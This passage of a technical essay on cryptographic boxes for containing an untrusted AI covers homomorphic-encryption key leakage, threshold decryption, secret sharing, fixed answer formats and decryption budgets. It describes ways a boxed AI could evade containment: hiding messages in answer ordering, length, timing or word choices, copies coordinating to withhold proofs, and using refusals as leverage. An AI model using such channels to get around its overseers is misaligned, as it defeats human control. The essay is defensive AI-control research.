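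An attacker may be able to recover the key without seeing any decrypted messages. The survey describes a client who asks the cloud to repeat a computation whenever the result makes no sense. From these requests, a malicious cloud learns whether its altered ciphertexts decrypted to something meaningful, and enough such reactions can reveal the key. A key holder who reruns a round because the decrypted answer is garbled gives away the same information. It is therefore safer to check ciphertexts before decrypting them. If the check doesn't use the secret key, a refusal cannot reveal anything about the key.

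### Altering a permitted result

An attacker can also start from a legitimate result and change it slightly. *IND-CPAC* (Chaturvedi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) studies servers that can decrypt only the result of one agreed function. An email provider, for example, might learn whether an encrypted message is spam without being able to read it. The paper shows that if the server can alter the result before decryption, it can measure the noise and recover the key, even in an exact scheme.

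In the toy scheme from earlier, the ciphertext with a = (10, 7) and b = 86 has the value 21 before rounding and decrypts to 1. The evaluator adds 12 to b and submits the ciphertext again, which raises the value to 33, but the release is still 1. Adding 18 instead gives 39 and a release of 2. Adding 15 gives 36, which is exactly halfway and also produces 2 if the key holder rounds up. Adding 14 gives 35 and a release of 1, so the result changes at 15. Without noise it would have changed at 12, so the noise is −3, and the observer learns the exact equation 10x + 7y = 65. Each test halves the range of possible noise values, so five releases are always enough for one toy ciphertext.

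Chaturvedi and colleagues carried out the attack on TFHE with a 630-bit key. They measured the noise in 1,112 ciphertexts, which took 35,792 decryptions and about 15 minutes on a workstation. At one decryption a day, the same attack would take 98 years. The attack is a serious threat mainly where a machine decrypts automatically and nobody monitors how often it does so.

Chaturvedi and colleagues argue that protecting the final ciphertext is enough to stop this particular attack, because if the server alters an earlier ciphertext, noise from other ciphertexts spoils the measurement. Their example doesn't support this. In it, the server alters one ciphertext and then adds another to it, but the alteration appears unchanged in the sum, so the server can measure the noise of the sum. Bootstrapping doesn't reliably help either, because it is a decryption carried out under encryption. An alteration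 that pushes the input past the rounding limit changes the message inside, which may change the released answer. Chaturvedi and colleagues do recommend checking the whole computation in case other attacks exist, and the box needs at least that check.

### Trusted evaluators and logs

The simplest form of admission control is to use an evaluator the key holder trusts. This evaluator runs only the agreed interpreter and keeps a log with a cryptographic fingerprint of the circuit, the evaluation key, the input ciphertexts and the result of every step. The key holder decrypts only the ciphertext identified as the answer in the last entry.

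Since the evaluator's operations usually involve no randomness, an auditor can repeat any step and compare the results exactly. Repeating every step takes as much computation as the original run. Checking a random 1% of the steps takes far less and would almost certainly expose an attacker who has to tamper with thousands of releases. It offers little protection against an attacker who swaps encrypted key bits into a single answer, because someone who alters only one step has a 99% chance of escaping detection.

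The key holder can also have several independent evaluators run the same computation and decrypt only if all the outputs are identical. Smart proposed using agreement among evaluators for this purpose. Because every output must match, one honest evaluator is enough to expose any tampering. However, each evaluator must run the full computation, and any of them can block a release by returning a wrong result. Agreement is also weak evidence against tampering if all the evaluators run the same compromised software.

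Some processors have protected areas whose contents even the operating system can't change. Running the entire homomorphic computation in such an area might offer the same assurance with one machine, but Chaturvedi and colleagues consider this impractical because of the amount of data and work involved. Anything run outside the protected area is open to tampering.

### Proofs of correct evaluation

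A key holder who trusts no evaluator can require a proof that a particular circuit, applied to particular input ciphertexts, gives a particular output ciphertext. The proof can be a *succinct non-interactive argument*, or SNARG, which is a short piece of data that is easy to check and that a cheating evaluator cannot feasibly produce for a false statement. The evaluator creates the proof along with the output ciphertext, and the key holder checks the proof before using the key.

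Manulis and Nguyen (2024) showed in *Fully Homomorphic Encryption Beyond IND-CCA1 Security* that such a proof isn't enough to make a scheme IND-CCA1 secure, although researchers at first believed it was. Walter (2024) explains in *What Have SNARGs Ever Done for FHE?* that an attacker can tamper with the inputs and then honestly evaluate a circuit on them, even one that just returns its input. The attacker then has a malformed ciphertext with a valid proof.

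Chaturvedi and colleagues' solution seems open to this objection. Their proof shows only that the output is the result of applying some supported function to a list of input ciphertexts. Their definition of decryption doesn't require these inputs to be the ones the client encrypted.

Walter proposes that the key holder encrypt all the inputs, keep a copy of them and specify the function. Each answer must then come with a proof that it was computed by applying that function to exactly those inputs. Walter also proposes a matching security definition, *semi-active security*, in which the attacker can submit any ciphertext for decryption but must say how it was computed, and the decryption procedure can check this claim. As in IND-CPA-D, the challenger decrypts only if the claimed computation gives the same result for both of the attacker's messages. The definition covers exact schemes in which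 only the key holder can encrypt.

This suits a box in which the key holder encrypts both the program and the questions. The program's memory needs an extra step, because each round takes in ciphertexts that the previous round produced and the key holder did not encrypt. The key holder can store a fingerprint of the memory after each proved round and require the next proof to start from memory that matches it. The proofs then link every answer back to the original encryptions.

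The key holder also has to apply the check strictly. Walter constructs a scheme that fails because it tolerates inputs in the wrong order. Suppose a circuit takes two inputs and returns the second. The attacker supplies a known 0 followed by a secret bit, so the output is the secret bit. It then claims to have supplied them in the opposite order, which would make the output a harmless 0. A strict key holder refuses to decrypt because the proof doesn't match the claim, but one that also accepts proofs valid for the swapped order decrypts the secret bit.

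If outsiders encrypt their own questions, the key holder cannot rely on stored copies. Manulis and Nguyen handle this case by linking every evaluated ciphertext to its original inputs and requiring evidence that those inputs are well formed. Their definition, called security against verified chosen-ciphertext attacks, is stronger than IND-CCA1 and compatible with bootstrapping. Their conference slides, *FHE Beyond IND-CCA1 Security*, describe it as the strongest notion known to be achievable for fully homomorphic encryption. According to Walter, the drawback is that the evaluator must prove both that the inputs passed their own checks and that it computed correctly, and that the construction needs a type of proof with stronger guarantees than most practical systems provide.

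Manulis and Nguyen's construction also relies on the random oracle model, which treats a hash function as a perfectly random table. Yang, Yu and Susilo (2026) avoid that idealization and achieve security stronger than IND-CCA1 from the same kind of lattice assumption that ordinary fully homomorphic encryption needs. Their scheme is "1-hop", which normally means that the evaluator can compute on fresh encryptions but not on the results. That would not be enough for a box that carries encrypted memory from round to round, because it has to compute on earlier results.

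Proofs still take a lot of computation, even in the simpler setting. Early proof systems could not handle bootstrapping. Chaturvedi and colleagues cite newer ones that can, but say that the proofs grow with the size of the circuit and leave more compact proofs to future work. An AI program might need billions of bootstrappings for one answer, and the evaluator would have to prove that it did each one correctly. According to the project page *Verifiable Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, many schemes designed to withstand chosen-ciphertext attacks are too inefficient to implement or require tools even more powerful than homomorphic encryption. For now, repeating the computation on several evaluators looks like the more realistic option for sizeable programs.

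### A key that decrypts only permitted results

Logs and proofs protect the key from a dishonest evaluator, but a key holder can ignore them and decrypt whatever they like. In the comments on his 2010 post, Christiano suggested destroying the original key and leaving only a restricted one that can decrypt legitimate outputs. He said the existing cryptosystem had no such key, but he was confident that people could work one out if they found the problem interesting.

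*Functional encryption* comes close to this. A key for a function f lets its owner compute f(x) from an encryption of x and learn nothing else about x. For the box, x would be the program and its question. The function f would run the program, apply the checker, and return the answer if it passes or a fixed refusal if it doesn't. Nobody could use this key to read a rejected answer.

Chaturvedi and colleagues describe a 2013 construction by Goldwasser and others that combines three tools. The first is ordinary homomorphic encryption, which produces an encrypted f(x). The second is a *garbled circuit*, a scrambled circuit that someone can run without seeing what is inside. The client puts the decryption procedure and the secret key in this circuit. To run it, the server needs one label for each bit of the ciphertext, with different labels for 0 and 1. The client can't send only the matching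 labels, because it doesn't know what the encrypted f(x) will be. The third tool, attribute-based encryption, therefore encrypts both labels for every bit and lets the server decrypt only the one that matches the correct evaluation of f.

Chaturvedi and colleagues claim that a malicious server can defeat this construction by altering the encrypted result to obtain the wrong labels. This is doubtful because, by their own definition of attribute-based encryption, the server learns nothing about the label that doesn't match, and changing its copy of the result shouldn't alter that. Their experiment shows what happens when a server can submit altered ciphertexts for decryption, but not that the server can do so here.

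The restricted key has other drawbacks for a box. The attribute-based scheme has to reproduce the homomorphic evaluation to decide which labels to open, and this extra layer of cryptography further slows a computation that is already slow. Whoever generates the keys also holds a master key at first, and everyone else has to trust them to destroy it. Finally, an evaluator with the restricted key can release outputs without a person's involvement. If it can also encrypt new questions, it could run the function as often as it likes, and limiting the number of releases would need a separate mechanism.

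### Splitting the key among several holders

Threshold decryption splits the key into shares so that nobody holds all of it, and some minimum number of holders must cooperate to decrypt anything. Each holder can inspect the log or the proof before contributing, so one curious or corrupted holder can't decrypt a forbidden ciphertext alone.

The toy key (3, 5) can be split into the shares (40, 12) and (60, 90), which add up to (100, 102), or (3, 5) modulo 97. To decrypt the ciphertext with a = (10, 7) and b = 86, each holder multiplies a by their own share. The first gets 484, which is 96 modulo 97, and the second gets 1,230, which is 66. These results add up to 162, or 65 modulo 97, and subtracting that from b gives 86 − 65 = 21.

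Although the scheme is exact, both holders now know the value before rounding, which gives them the equation 10x + 7y = 65, just as in an approximate scheme. The first holder's contribution also gives the second holder an exact equation about the first holder's share. After two decryptions, the second holder would know that share and could decrypt alone.

Each holder therefore has to add a random *mask* to their contribution. If the first adds 4 and the second subtracts 2, the value before rounding becomes 19 instead of 21, which still rounds to 24. A holder can subtract their own mask, so only another holder's mask can hide the noise from them. If all but one of the holders collude, the remaining holder's mask has to be large enough to hide the noise by itself.

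*On the practical CPAD security of “exact” and threshold FHE schemes and libraries* (Checri, Sirdey and colleagues, 2024) concludes that every holder of a key share is a potential IND-CPA-D attacker, because holders see the ciphertexts and the decrypted results and can often encrypt their own messages. Checri and colleagues tested this on Lattigo, an open-source library that supports threshold decryption, with an attack that pushes ciphertexts to the point where rounding fails.

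Older versions of Lattigo let users turn the masks off, and the attack then worked as it does with a single key. Version 5 always adds masks, but by default they are only about as large as the noise in a fresh ciphertext. With five holders and these masks, Checri and colleagues recovered the key in 18 minutes, compared with under 7 minutes for a single key, partly because joint decryption is slower. Much larger masks, of a size suggested in the library's own examples, did not stop the attack either. It had to rely on ciphertexts whose noise happened to be exactly zero, which required about 50 times as many ciphertexts but was still practical. The attack failed only when the masks were sized for both the ciphertext's noise and the desired security level.

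Masks of that size need more room between messages, which requires larger parameters. Checri and colleagues found that multiplication took 1.1 to 4.3 times as long with five holders at 128-bit security, depending on the depth of the computation. The number of holders made little difference. For CKKS, which doesn't round, Checri and colleagues expect masks this large to obscure the result.

Boudgoust and Scholl (2023) proved in *Simple Threshold (Fully Homomorphic) Encryption from LWE with Polynomial Modulus* that much smaller masks are enough if the designers set a limit on the number of decryptions in advance. The holders then have to count their decryptions and stop at the limit, because the proof doesn't cover any beyond it.

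When the key is split among several holders, they must still check what they decrypt. If they all approve requests automatically, a forbidden ciphertext gets decrypted as easily as it would with a single key holder. Splitting the key is worthwhile only if the holders check independently, preferably with different software and different employers.

### Secret sharing instead of encryption

A proposal from July 2026 would avoid the need for a decryption key by using *secure multi-party computation*, in which at least three parties compute on shares of the data. Cryptographers have known how to do this since the 1980s. The parties run a fixed public circuit that takes the program as data, as a homomorphic interpreter does.

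To share the number 5 modulo 97, its owner picks a random line whose value at zero is 5, such as 5 + 20x. The three parties receive the line's values at 1, 2 and 3, which are 25, 45 and 65. One share reveals nothing about the secret, because a line through that point can have any value at zero. Any two shares determine the line and thus the secret.

If the parties also share the number 2 with the line 2 + 3x, their shares are 5, 8 and 11. To add the two secrets, each party adds its own shares. The sums are 30, 53 and 76, which lie on a line whose value at zero is 7. Multiplication is harder because when each party multiplies its shares, the results are 28, 69 and 36 modulo 97, which lie on a parabola. The parabola has the correct value of 10 at zero, but determining it takes three points, so the method needs at least three parties. They then exchange randomly masked values to get back to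 a line before the next multiplication.

The released answer contains no noise, and the parties choose new random lines for new values, so an observer who collects many answers has no common key to solve for. The protection also doesn't depend on learning with errors being hard, because a single share reveals nothing about the secret, even to someone with unlimited computing power. Noise bounds, added noise and key changes are therefore unnecessary.

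The computation is also much faster. In a demonstration, one step of a large pattern in Conway's Game of Life, a simple simulation on a grid, took about a second, three times as long as without any protection. However, all three parties ran inside one program, so messages between them took no time. In a real system, the parties have to communicate once for every layer of multiplications. If they are one kilometre apart, the signal takes about 3.3 microseconds, so a billion successive layers would add just under an hour. If they are on opposite sides of the Earth, the delay is about 0.05 seconds per layer, and the same computation would take more than a year and a half.

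In return, the builders must assume that the parties don't collude. Any two of the three can combine their shares and read everything, including the program's memory and its rejected answers. They need no mathematical attack and leave no trace. Anyone who obtains two parties' disks from the same round, even an old one, can also reconstruct what the program was doing. With five parties, the system can be set up to withstand collusion by any two, but this requires more machines and more communication. The basic protocol also assumes that everyone follows the rules. If one of three parties submits a false share of the final answer, the three points no longer lie on a line. This shows that something is wrong but not who cheated, because any two of the points determine an equally plausible line. Identifying a single false share takes at least four parties, and catching false values during the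 computation takes additional steps.

Threshold decryption also relies on people not colluding, but the key holders can keep their shares offline between releases. In multi-party computation, the computers that hold the shares have to stay connected and exchange messages throughout the run, which gives an intruder more opportunities to break into two of them.

Secret sharing does not limit the message, because when the parties combine their shares of an answer, they see whatever the program has written there.

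## Fixing the form of the answer

Even when the key is well protected, the program still writes the answer that leaves the box. The builders can limit how much it communicates by fixing the allowed forms of an answer in advance. The *capacity* of a release is log₂ of the number of outcomes that the program can cause and an observer can distinguish. For example, a choice among 1,024 answers carries at most 10 bits.

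Refusals count as outcomes, so a program that can answer yes, answer no or decline has a capacity of log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Releasing "no" whenever the program has no answer reduces this to one bit, but readers then can't tell a real "no" from a failure. *enclawed* (2026), a security framework for AI assistants, similarly bounds the leakage of one message at log₂(|D| + 1) bits, where |D| is the number of capabilities the software has declared in advance. A format with |D| permitted answers and one refusal has the same capacity. If a person reads each answer and withholds the suspicious ones, withholding is also an outcome that the program can trigger.

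Length matters most when the content is tightly restricted. Letting the program write up to 100 bits instead of exactly 100 adds only about one bit of possible leakage. But if only one answer is correct and the program may add up to 1,000 spaces after it, the number of spaces can carry almost 10 bits. Every answer should therefore have the same length.

The time at which an answer arrives can leak more information than the answer itself. Suppose the key holder checks a "finished" flag every minute for ten hours and publishes a yes/no answer as soon as the flag is set. There are 600 possible times with two answers each, plus the case where the program never finishes, so the output can leak up to 10.2 bits instead of one. In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010), a follow-up to *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, Christiano avoids this by accepting answers only during the first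 ten minutes and always reporting the result after exactly ten minutes.

Encryption makes a fixed release time easy to enforce, because the evaluator runs the same circuit whatever the program does. The interpreter stores a finished answer until the last step. The drawback is that easy questions take as long as hard ones. Letting the program choose between a one-hour and a ten-hour deadline would double the number of outcomes and add one bit to the possible leak. If the operators choose the deadline before the run, the program can't use it to leak information.

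### Questions with one valid answer

Suppose the operators ask for the prime factors of 1,001. The program can list 7, 11 and 13 in any of six orders, so its choice of order can carry up to log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. The factors of a product of 20 different primes can be listed in 20! orders, which can carry about 61 bits, enough to spell any 12-letter message.

Suppose the task is to factor a large number, and the format requires the prime factors in ascending order, each with a fixed number of binary digits. Only one answer is then valid. The program can only give that answer or fail, so it controls one bit of information. The factors may be thousands of bits long and very informative to someone who couldn't have found them, but the program doesn't choose any of those bits.

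The checker has to enforce every condition. If it only checks that the factors multiply to 1,001, the program can also send 7 · 143, 11 · 91, 13 · 77 or 1,001 itself. The program then has five answers to choose from, even if it must list the factors in ascending order.

Suppose the operators ask for any proof of a theorem. If the proof has ten variables and the program can name each with a different letter of the alphabet, the names alone can carry up to 44 bits. Twelve lemmas that don't depend on one another can appear in any order, which adds almost 29 bits. The checker could rename the variables and sort the lemmas, but the program would still choose the method of proof and might include unnecessary steps. These choices are hard to count, so the only safe bound is the length of the text, which is 80,000 bits for 10,000 characters of 8 bits each. Christiano warned that even a valid proof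 of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, might contain an encoded threat.

If the operators only want to know whether the theorem is provable, they can keep the proof encrypted and release only the checker's verdict. The program can't obtain a "yes" without a valid proof, so it can only choose whether to supply one it has found. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) similarly argues that a test of compliance with such agreements can be used to extract little information if it outputs only "pass" or "fail".

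### Choosing among several valid answers

When a question has several valid answers, the builders can define one of them as the *canonical* answer and reject the rest. For a proof, this might be the shortest one, with ties broken alphabetically. However, the checker must be able to confirm that an answer is canonical. Checking that a number's factors are in ascending order is easy, but confirming that a proof is the shortest might require ruling out every shorter text.

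Christiano tried to avoid this problem by asking a series of yes/no questions, each to a new copy of the program. The first copies have to find a proof of length 1, then 2, and so on until one succeeds. Later copies have to find a proof of that length that begins with a given prefix, which he extends one bit at a time by trying 0 and then 1. The answers spell out the alphabetically first of the shortest proofs that the program can find, using about two questions per bit.

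He also described a faster version that uses random conditions, each met by about half of all possible proofs. If there are N valid proofs, about N/2ᵏ of them meet k conditions, so with k close to log₂ N only one or two remain. The operators find the right length and then the right number of conditions by repeatedly halving the range. For a proof a trillion bits long, each search takes about 40 questions. By then only one proof should qualify, and the last copy releases it in full.

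Both versions require each copy to produce a proof whenever it can. Christiano wanted to ensure this by rewarding copies that succeed and punishing those that fail. Commenters objected that the copies might coordinate without communicating, because each could predict what the others would do. The copies could then all withhold the shorter proofs until the search reached one containing a harmful message. The checker can't detect this, since it can verify a proof but not a claim that the program was unable to find one. Christiano later added, "This scheme doesn't work." In the factorization example, withholding an answer doesn't let the program choose another.

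### Restricting form instead of screening content

Screening text for harmful content would allow longer answers, but it is harder to show that this is safe. In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) proved that some harmful output can get past any efficient filter, even one that runs for longer than the language model that wrote the output. They start with a harmless model and construct another whose outputs the filter can't distinguish from harmless ones. The second model locks a message in a puzzle set to take much longer to solve than the filter can run, and hides it in its random choices between possible next words. Someone outside may have enough time to solve the puzzle and read the message.

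The proof assumes that such puzzles exist. It also concerns a specially constructed model and a form of harm that is slow to recognize, so it doesn't show that filters fail on ordinary models. Ball and colleagues note that filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to determine. But builders who rely on screening have to argue that their untrusted program isn't hiding messages this way. Builders who fix the format don't need that argument, because a one-bit answer carries at most one bit under any encoding. If only one answer is valid, the program can't hide a message in its choice of words.

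### Applying the format before decryption

The circuit has to impose the format while the answer is still encrypted. If the key holder decrypts a full text and then reduces it to "yes" or "no", the program's unrestricted message has already reached the key holder's machine. The checker computes an encrypted verdict v, which is 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it doesn't. The circuit multiplies every bit of the answer by v, so a rejected answer of 1011 becomes 0000, which the builders reserve for refusals. The key holder decrypts only the product, or only v if the verdict is enough.

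A ciphertext may have room for more data than the answer format allows. In the toy scheme, each ciphertext holds a number from 0 to 3, so a program that writes a "one-bit" answer directly into it can send two bits by using all four values. Practical schemes can pack thousands of numbers into one ciphertext, and the program could use any spare position for a message. The circuit should therefore end with a step that turns every nonzero verdict into 1 and sets all unused positions to zero.

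One commenter suggested adding a simple hardware switch outside the box to let through only the first bit. The switch would be a useful backup if the circuit contained a mistake, but the device in front of it would still receive the entire decrypted message.

With an approximate scheme, even a one-bit verdict still contains noise after decryption, and that noise can leak the key. The checker can't remove the noise under encryption because its own output is another noisy ciphertext. The key holder has to round the result or add random noise to hide the original noise before publishing the result. Rounding is safe only if the value is always close to 0 or 1. If the program can make the checker produce 0.5, the noise determines which way the result rounds, and the published bit reveals whether the noise was positive or negative.

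### A checker that its builders can verify

Christiano wanted a checker simple enough for its builders to verify. It has to work correctly for every string the program can submit. Tests on typical answers can't establish this, because the program may search for a string that the checker wrongly accepts. *Containment Verification* (2026) describes this kind of guarantee for a software layer between an AI and the outside world. The layer accepts only predefined types of action, and a machine-checked proof shows that its output complies with the policy whatever action the AI chooses. The guarantee doesn't depend on the AI's intentions, but it doesn't cover the operating system and hardware underneath.

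The checker should be a separate part of the circuit, because a program that shares memory with it might overwrite it. If the checker releases only a verdict, the program can't send more than one bit, even when an error in the checker makes the verdict wrong. A checker that passes on whole answers can release a full-length message after a single wrong acceptance.

For mathematical proofs, the checker can be small. It only has to decide whether a given text is a valid proof. A commenter on the follow-up post objected that Gödel's incompleteness theorem makes a secure checker impossible, but Christiano pointed out that the theorem itself assumes a program can check proofs. The theorem shows that some statements can be neither proved nor disproved within a given formal system, which limits programs that search for proofs.

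Ordinary programming errors are a more realistic concern. Another commenter estimated that very good code contains about one error per 10,000 lines. At that rate, a 500-line checker has about a 5% chance of containing an error, while a 10,000-line checker probably contains at least one. The overhead of encrypted computation is another reason to keep the checker small.

Builders could also require an answer to pass two different checkers. A commenter on Christiano's first post calculated that if each checker has a 50% chance of an exploitable flaw, the chance that both do is 25%. Another commenter replied that nobody could be confident the two chances were independent.

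The program can make its answer easier to check by supplying evidence. *Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI systems return each answer with a machine-checkable proof. In a box, this proof can stay encrypted. For the factorization, the program could give the checker a certificate that each factor is prime, and the key holder would decrypt only the factors. The program may have many ways to write the certificates, but observers never see them.

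### Misleading answers and refusals

An answer that satisfies the checker can still be dangerous or misleading. Christiano's example was a program that correctly predicts the motion of galaxies but is also a destructive AI. Releasing only the checker's verdict prevents anyone from running such a program, but the operators may still read too much into the verdict. If the checker accepts any short formula that fits a set of measurements, the untrusted AI may find one that fits only those measurements. The operators can make this harder by giving some measurements only to the checker.

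The program can also refuse to answer. One commenter argued that even a single bit gives it too much control if the operators need that bit to be 1. Another compared the program to an inventor who is imprisoned by a dictator to build a weapon and shows him impressive prototypes while asking for more resources. The box would keep any prototypes encrypted, but a refusal could have a similar effect. A third commenter noted that the operators might respond by trying a similar program with more resources. They might also start to accept longer answers. The operators can't force the program to answer, but if they decide before the first run how they will respond to a refusal, and stick to it, the program can't use refusals to get better conditions.

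### How many bits are tolerable

Many useful tasks need long answers that can take many forms. A piece of software usually takes thousands of bits, and no rule picks out one correct version. Splitting the answer into yes/no questions doesn't solve this, because 10,000 one-bit releases can carry as much as one release of 10,000 bits. The operators can sometimes write the options themselves. If they list 16 chemical compounds and ask which is most likely to work as a drug, the program's choice carries about 4.1 bits, counting refusal as a 17th option.

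There is no agreement on how many bits are safe to release. Lysandre Terrisse, who works on cryptographic boxes for AI, expects that 256 bits, or 32 characters of text, would be too many if people outside the box examined them thoroughly. Terrisse wouldn't approve a project to build a superintelligence even if nobody planned to decrypt any of its output.

Christiano was willing to release a complete proof, as long as the program could not influence which proof it was. A commenter on his first post doubted that text and diagrams on a page could take control of a reader quickly and reliably. All of these are opinions, and no one cited an experiment to support them. The danger also depends on how people use the answer, since a single bit can do great harm if it decides whether they launch a missile.

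## Decryption budgets and rate limits

A box that publishes a one-bit answer every day releases 365 bits in a year, and an observer can combine them all to attack the key. The key holder can cap the total with a *decryption budget*, a fixed limit on the number of releases or total bits released under one key. A budget measured in bits gives a guarantee that holds whatever the program does, even if the noise is larger than expected or a forbidden ciphertext is decrypted.

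### Guessing the transcript

Suppose the transcript can take at most 2^L different values, so it carries at most L bits. Let A be any method of finding the secret key from the ciphertexts and the transcript, and let p be its probability of success. Someone who has never seen a release can guess a transcript at random and run A on it. The guess is right with probability at least 1/2^L, and A then succeeds with probability p, so they find the key with probability at least p/2^L. If no one without the releases can find the key in the same running time with probability greater than ε, then p is at most ε · 2^L.

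An attack's work factor is its running time divided by its chance of success. At security level λ, every attack that uses no releases has a work factor of at least about 2^λ operations. An attack that uses an L-bit transcript of releases therefore has a work factor of at least about 2^(λ−L), so each bit of transcript removes at most one bit of security.

In the toy scheme, this bound is exact. An observer who knows that both answers are 1 has 529 candidate keys before any decryption. If the key holder publishes values before rounding, each release is one of 23 numbers, because the message contributes 24 and the noise lies between −11 and 11. Two releases can produce 23 × 23 = 529 different transcripts, so they can raise the observer's chance of guessing the key by a factor of up to 529, from 1 in 529 to certainty. The observer found the key after two releases.

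The argument assumes only that the scheme is secure when nothing is released, so it covers an intruder who copies encrypted key bits into the answers. With a budget of 60 one-bit releases, the intruder learns at most 60 bits of a 630-bit TFHE key.

Choosing each question after reading the previous answer can make a few releases more useful to an observer, but it doesn't increase the number of possible transcripts. With three outcomes per round, there are 3^t possible transcripts after t rounds, whatever questions people ask. The guesser writes down a list of guesses for all t outcomes before the first round. In each round, they give A the next outcome on the list in place of the real release and submit whatever question A produces. If the whole list is right, A runs exactly as it would have with the real releases. The guesser needs ciphertexts and the ability to submit questions, so ε must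 apply to an attacker who has both, along with the evaluation key, and lacks only the releases.

### Facts other than the key

The bound applies to recovery of the whole key, but it doesn't protect every fact about the program's memory. A single released bit can reveal whether the memory contains a certain plan.

The guessing argument also fails for attacks that distinguish two cases, as in the IND-CPA game. When the guessed transcript is wrong, A may give the wrong answer more often than the right one, which can cancel the gain from the occasional correct guess. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues also caution in *Robustness of the Learning with Errors Assumption* that the step from hardness to leakage tolerance is less obvious for problems of this kind.

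*Overcoming Weak Expectations* gives bounds for the related case of a key that lacks d bits of randomness. When the attacker must produce something unpredictable, such as the key, the chance of success grows from ε to at most ε · 2^d. For certain distinguishing tasks, the bound on the attacker's advantage is the square root of ε · 2^d. With ε = 2⁻¹²⁸ and d = 32, the chance of finding the key is at most 2⁻⁹⁶, and the distinguishing advantage is at most 2⁻⁴⁸.

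### What uses up the budget

L must include every difference that the program can cause and an observer can see, including refusals, lengths, delays and the round at which the series ends. Suppose the operators plan 60 rounds with three possible outcomes each but may stop early if an answer looks suspicious. All the shorter transcripts together are half as numerous as the full-length ones, so the option to stop early adds about 0.6 bits in total.

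The key holder's behaviour can also reveal information that the budget doesn't count. For example, they might cancel the next round because of text they decrypted but didn't publish. Applying the answer format before decryption prevents this.

A long answer can use few bits of the budget. In the factorization task with a fixed format, the factors don't depend on the key, so the guesser can be given them in advance and only has to guess whether the program will answer. But if an intruder can replace the factors with other data, the answer's full length counts against the budget.

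Counting releases instead of bits can be badly misleading. Li and Micciancio's artificial scheme breaks at q + 1 decryptions. Each decryption releases a share as long as the key, so a budget in bits would be used up after the first one.

### A 128-bit example

In a scheme with a security level of 128 and a box that returns yes, no or a refusal, each round uses log₂ 3 bits, or about 1.585.

| Rounds | Bits in the transcript | Security still guaranteed |
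|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 128 bits |
| 32 | 50.7 | 77.3 bits |
| 60 | 95.1 | 32.9 bits |
| 80 | 126.8 | 1.2 bits |
| 81 | 128.4 | none |

After 60 rounds, the guarantee only rules out attacks that take fewer than about eight billion operations, which one ordinary computer can perform. The builders should therefore set the budget according to how much security they want to keep. If they want at least 80 bits, they can allow 30 rounds.

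They can also start with a higher security level. At λ = 256, the same box still has at least 129 bits of security after 80 rounds. With the modulus and noise held fixed, the security of a lattice scheme grows roughly in proportion to the length of its key, so the higher level needs a key about twice as long, which slows every encrypted operation.

### After the guarantee runs out

The key can still be safe after the guarantee runs out. If the scheme is exact and every decryption is correct, the releases reveal nothing about the key, so it is as safe after round 81 as it was at the start. The bound covers the worst case, in which the transcript consists entirely of the most useful facts about the key. Attackers using known methods learn much less from each answer, even when they choose the ciphertexts.

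*Bit Security Analysis of Lattice-Based KEMs under Plaintext-Checking Attacks*, by Mi, Jiang and Zhang, estimates how much security Kyber loses as an attacker learns about its decryptions. Kyber is a lattice-based method for agreeing on a shared key, which the US standards institute NIST chose for standardization. The attacker submits specially made ciphertexts and learns only whether each one decrypts to a particular message. For Kyber768, the estimated security falls from 182 bits to 128 after 444 answers and to 64 after 998. Each one-bit answer therefore removed about an eighth of a bit of security on average, whereas the guessing bound assumes a loss of up to one bit per answer and would have reached zero after 182.

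The key leaks slowly because the attack finds it one entry at a time. Each entry of a Kyber768 key lies between −2 and 2 and takes 2.31 answers on average to determine. Each known entry removes one dimension from the remaining mathematical problem. Chaturvedi and colleagues' attack on TFHE was even less efficient, needing about 57 decryptions per bit of the key.

A decryption budget just below the number of answers needed to recover the whole key is too high. Recovering all of a Kyber768 key takes 1,774 answers, but Mi and colleagues point out that an attacker can stop much earlier and compute the rest. For the smaller Kyber512, after 867 of the usual 1,312 answers, the remaining problem has only 32 bits of security. An attack with better-chosen questions might need fewer answers, and whoever sets the budget cannot know in advance how much such attacks will improve.

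### Learning with errors when part of the key has leaked

A lattice key is usually much longer than its security level. After 128 leaked bits, the guessing bound gives a 128-bit scheme no protection, although at least 502 bits of a 630-bit key might still be unknown. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that this generic argument would tolerate the leakage of a fixed fraction of the key only if breaking the scheme were about as hard as trying every key, and no common assumption is that strong.

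They proved a different kind of result for learning with errors. If the key is a list of bits and an observer's best single guess at it is right with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ, the key has *min-entropy* k. Finding it is at least as hard as an ordinary learning-with-errors problem whose key has about k/log₂ q random entries, where q is the modulus. More leakage lowers k and makes the problem easier, but the protection doesn't vanish at any fixed amount of leakage.

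In the proof, the random lists in the ciphertexts are the rows of a matrix A. If we ignore the messages, the observer sees A and As + x, where s is the key and x is the noise.

1. Replace A with BC + Z. The matrix C has only ℓ rows, B has only ℓ columns, and Z contains small random errors. Each column of BC + Z consists of noisy equations with ℓ unknowns, so nobody can efficiently distinguish the new matrix from a random one if learning with errors is hard for keys with ℓ entries.
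2. The observer now sees B(Cs) + Zs + x. Multiplication by C compresses the key into ℓ numbers. If s has enough min-entropy, these numbers are almost perfectly random, even though some facts about s have leaked.
3. Choose x so much larger than Z that adding Zs makes no noticeable difference. What remains is B(Cs) + x, an ordinary learning-with-errors problem with ℓ random unknowns.

The third step requires noise, and therefore a modulus, that grows faster than any polynomial in n. Later work reduced this growth to a polynomial. The compression in the second step also reduces the number of unknowns. With a 630-bit key and a 32-bit modulus, k/log₂ q is less than 20 before anything has leaked, and a problem with 20 unknowns offers no useful security. A guarantee based on 1,000 unknowns would require about 32,000 bits of the key to remain unknown.

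The theorem also covers leaks of any length that leave the key hard enough to compute, which would suit a box with a long transcript. However, the leaked information has to be a function of the key alone, whereas a wrong decryption also depends on the noise in a particular ciphertext. The encryption scheme that Goldwasser and colleagues built on the theorem uses a secret key for encryption and has no evaluation key, and they left open how to make a public-key scheme whose security declines as gradually. They mention an earlier proof by Akavia and others that Regev's public-key scheme withstands leakage, but its modulus must grow with the leaked fraction. The modulus has to be at least n² to tolerate a leak of half the key, and at least n¹⁰ for nine tenths, which is a 100-bit number when n is 1,000.

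These proofs show that learning with errors remains hard when a little of the key leaks, but they don't yet give a better security bound than λ − L for a box that uses bootstrapping.

### Estimating the damage from a known leak

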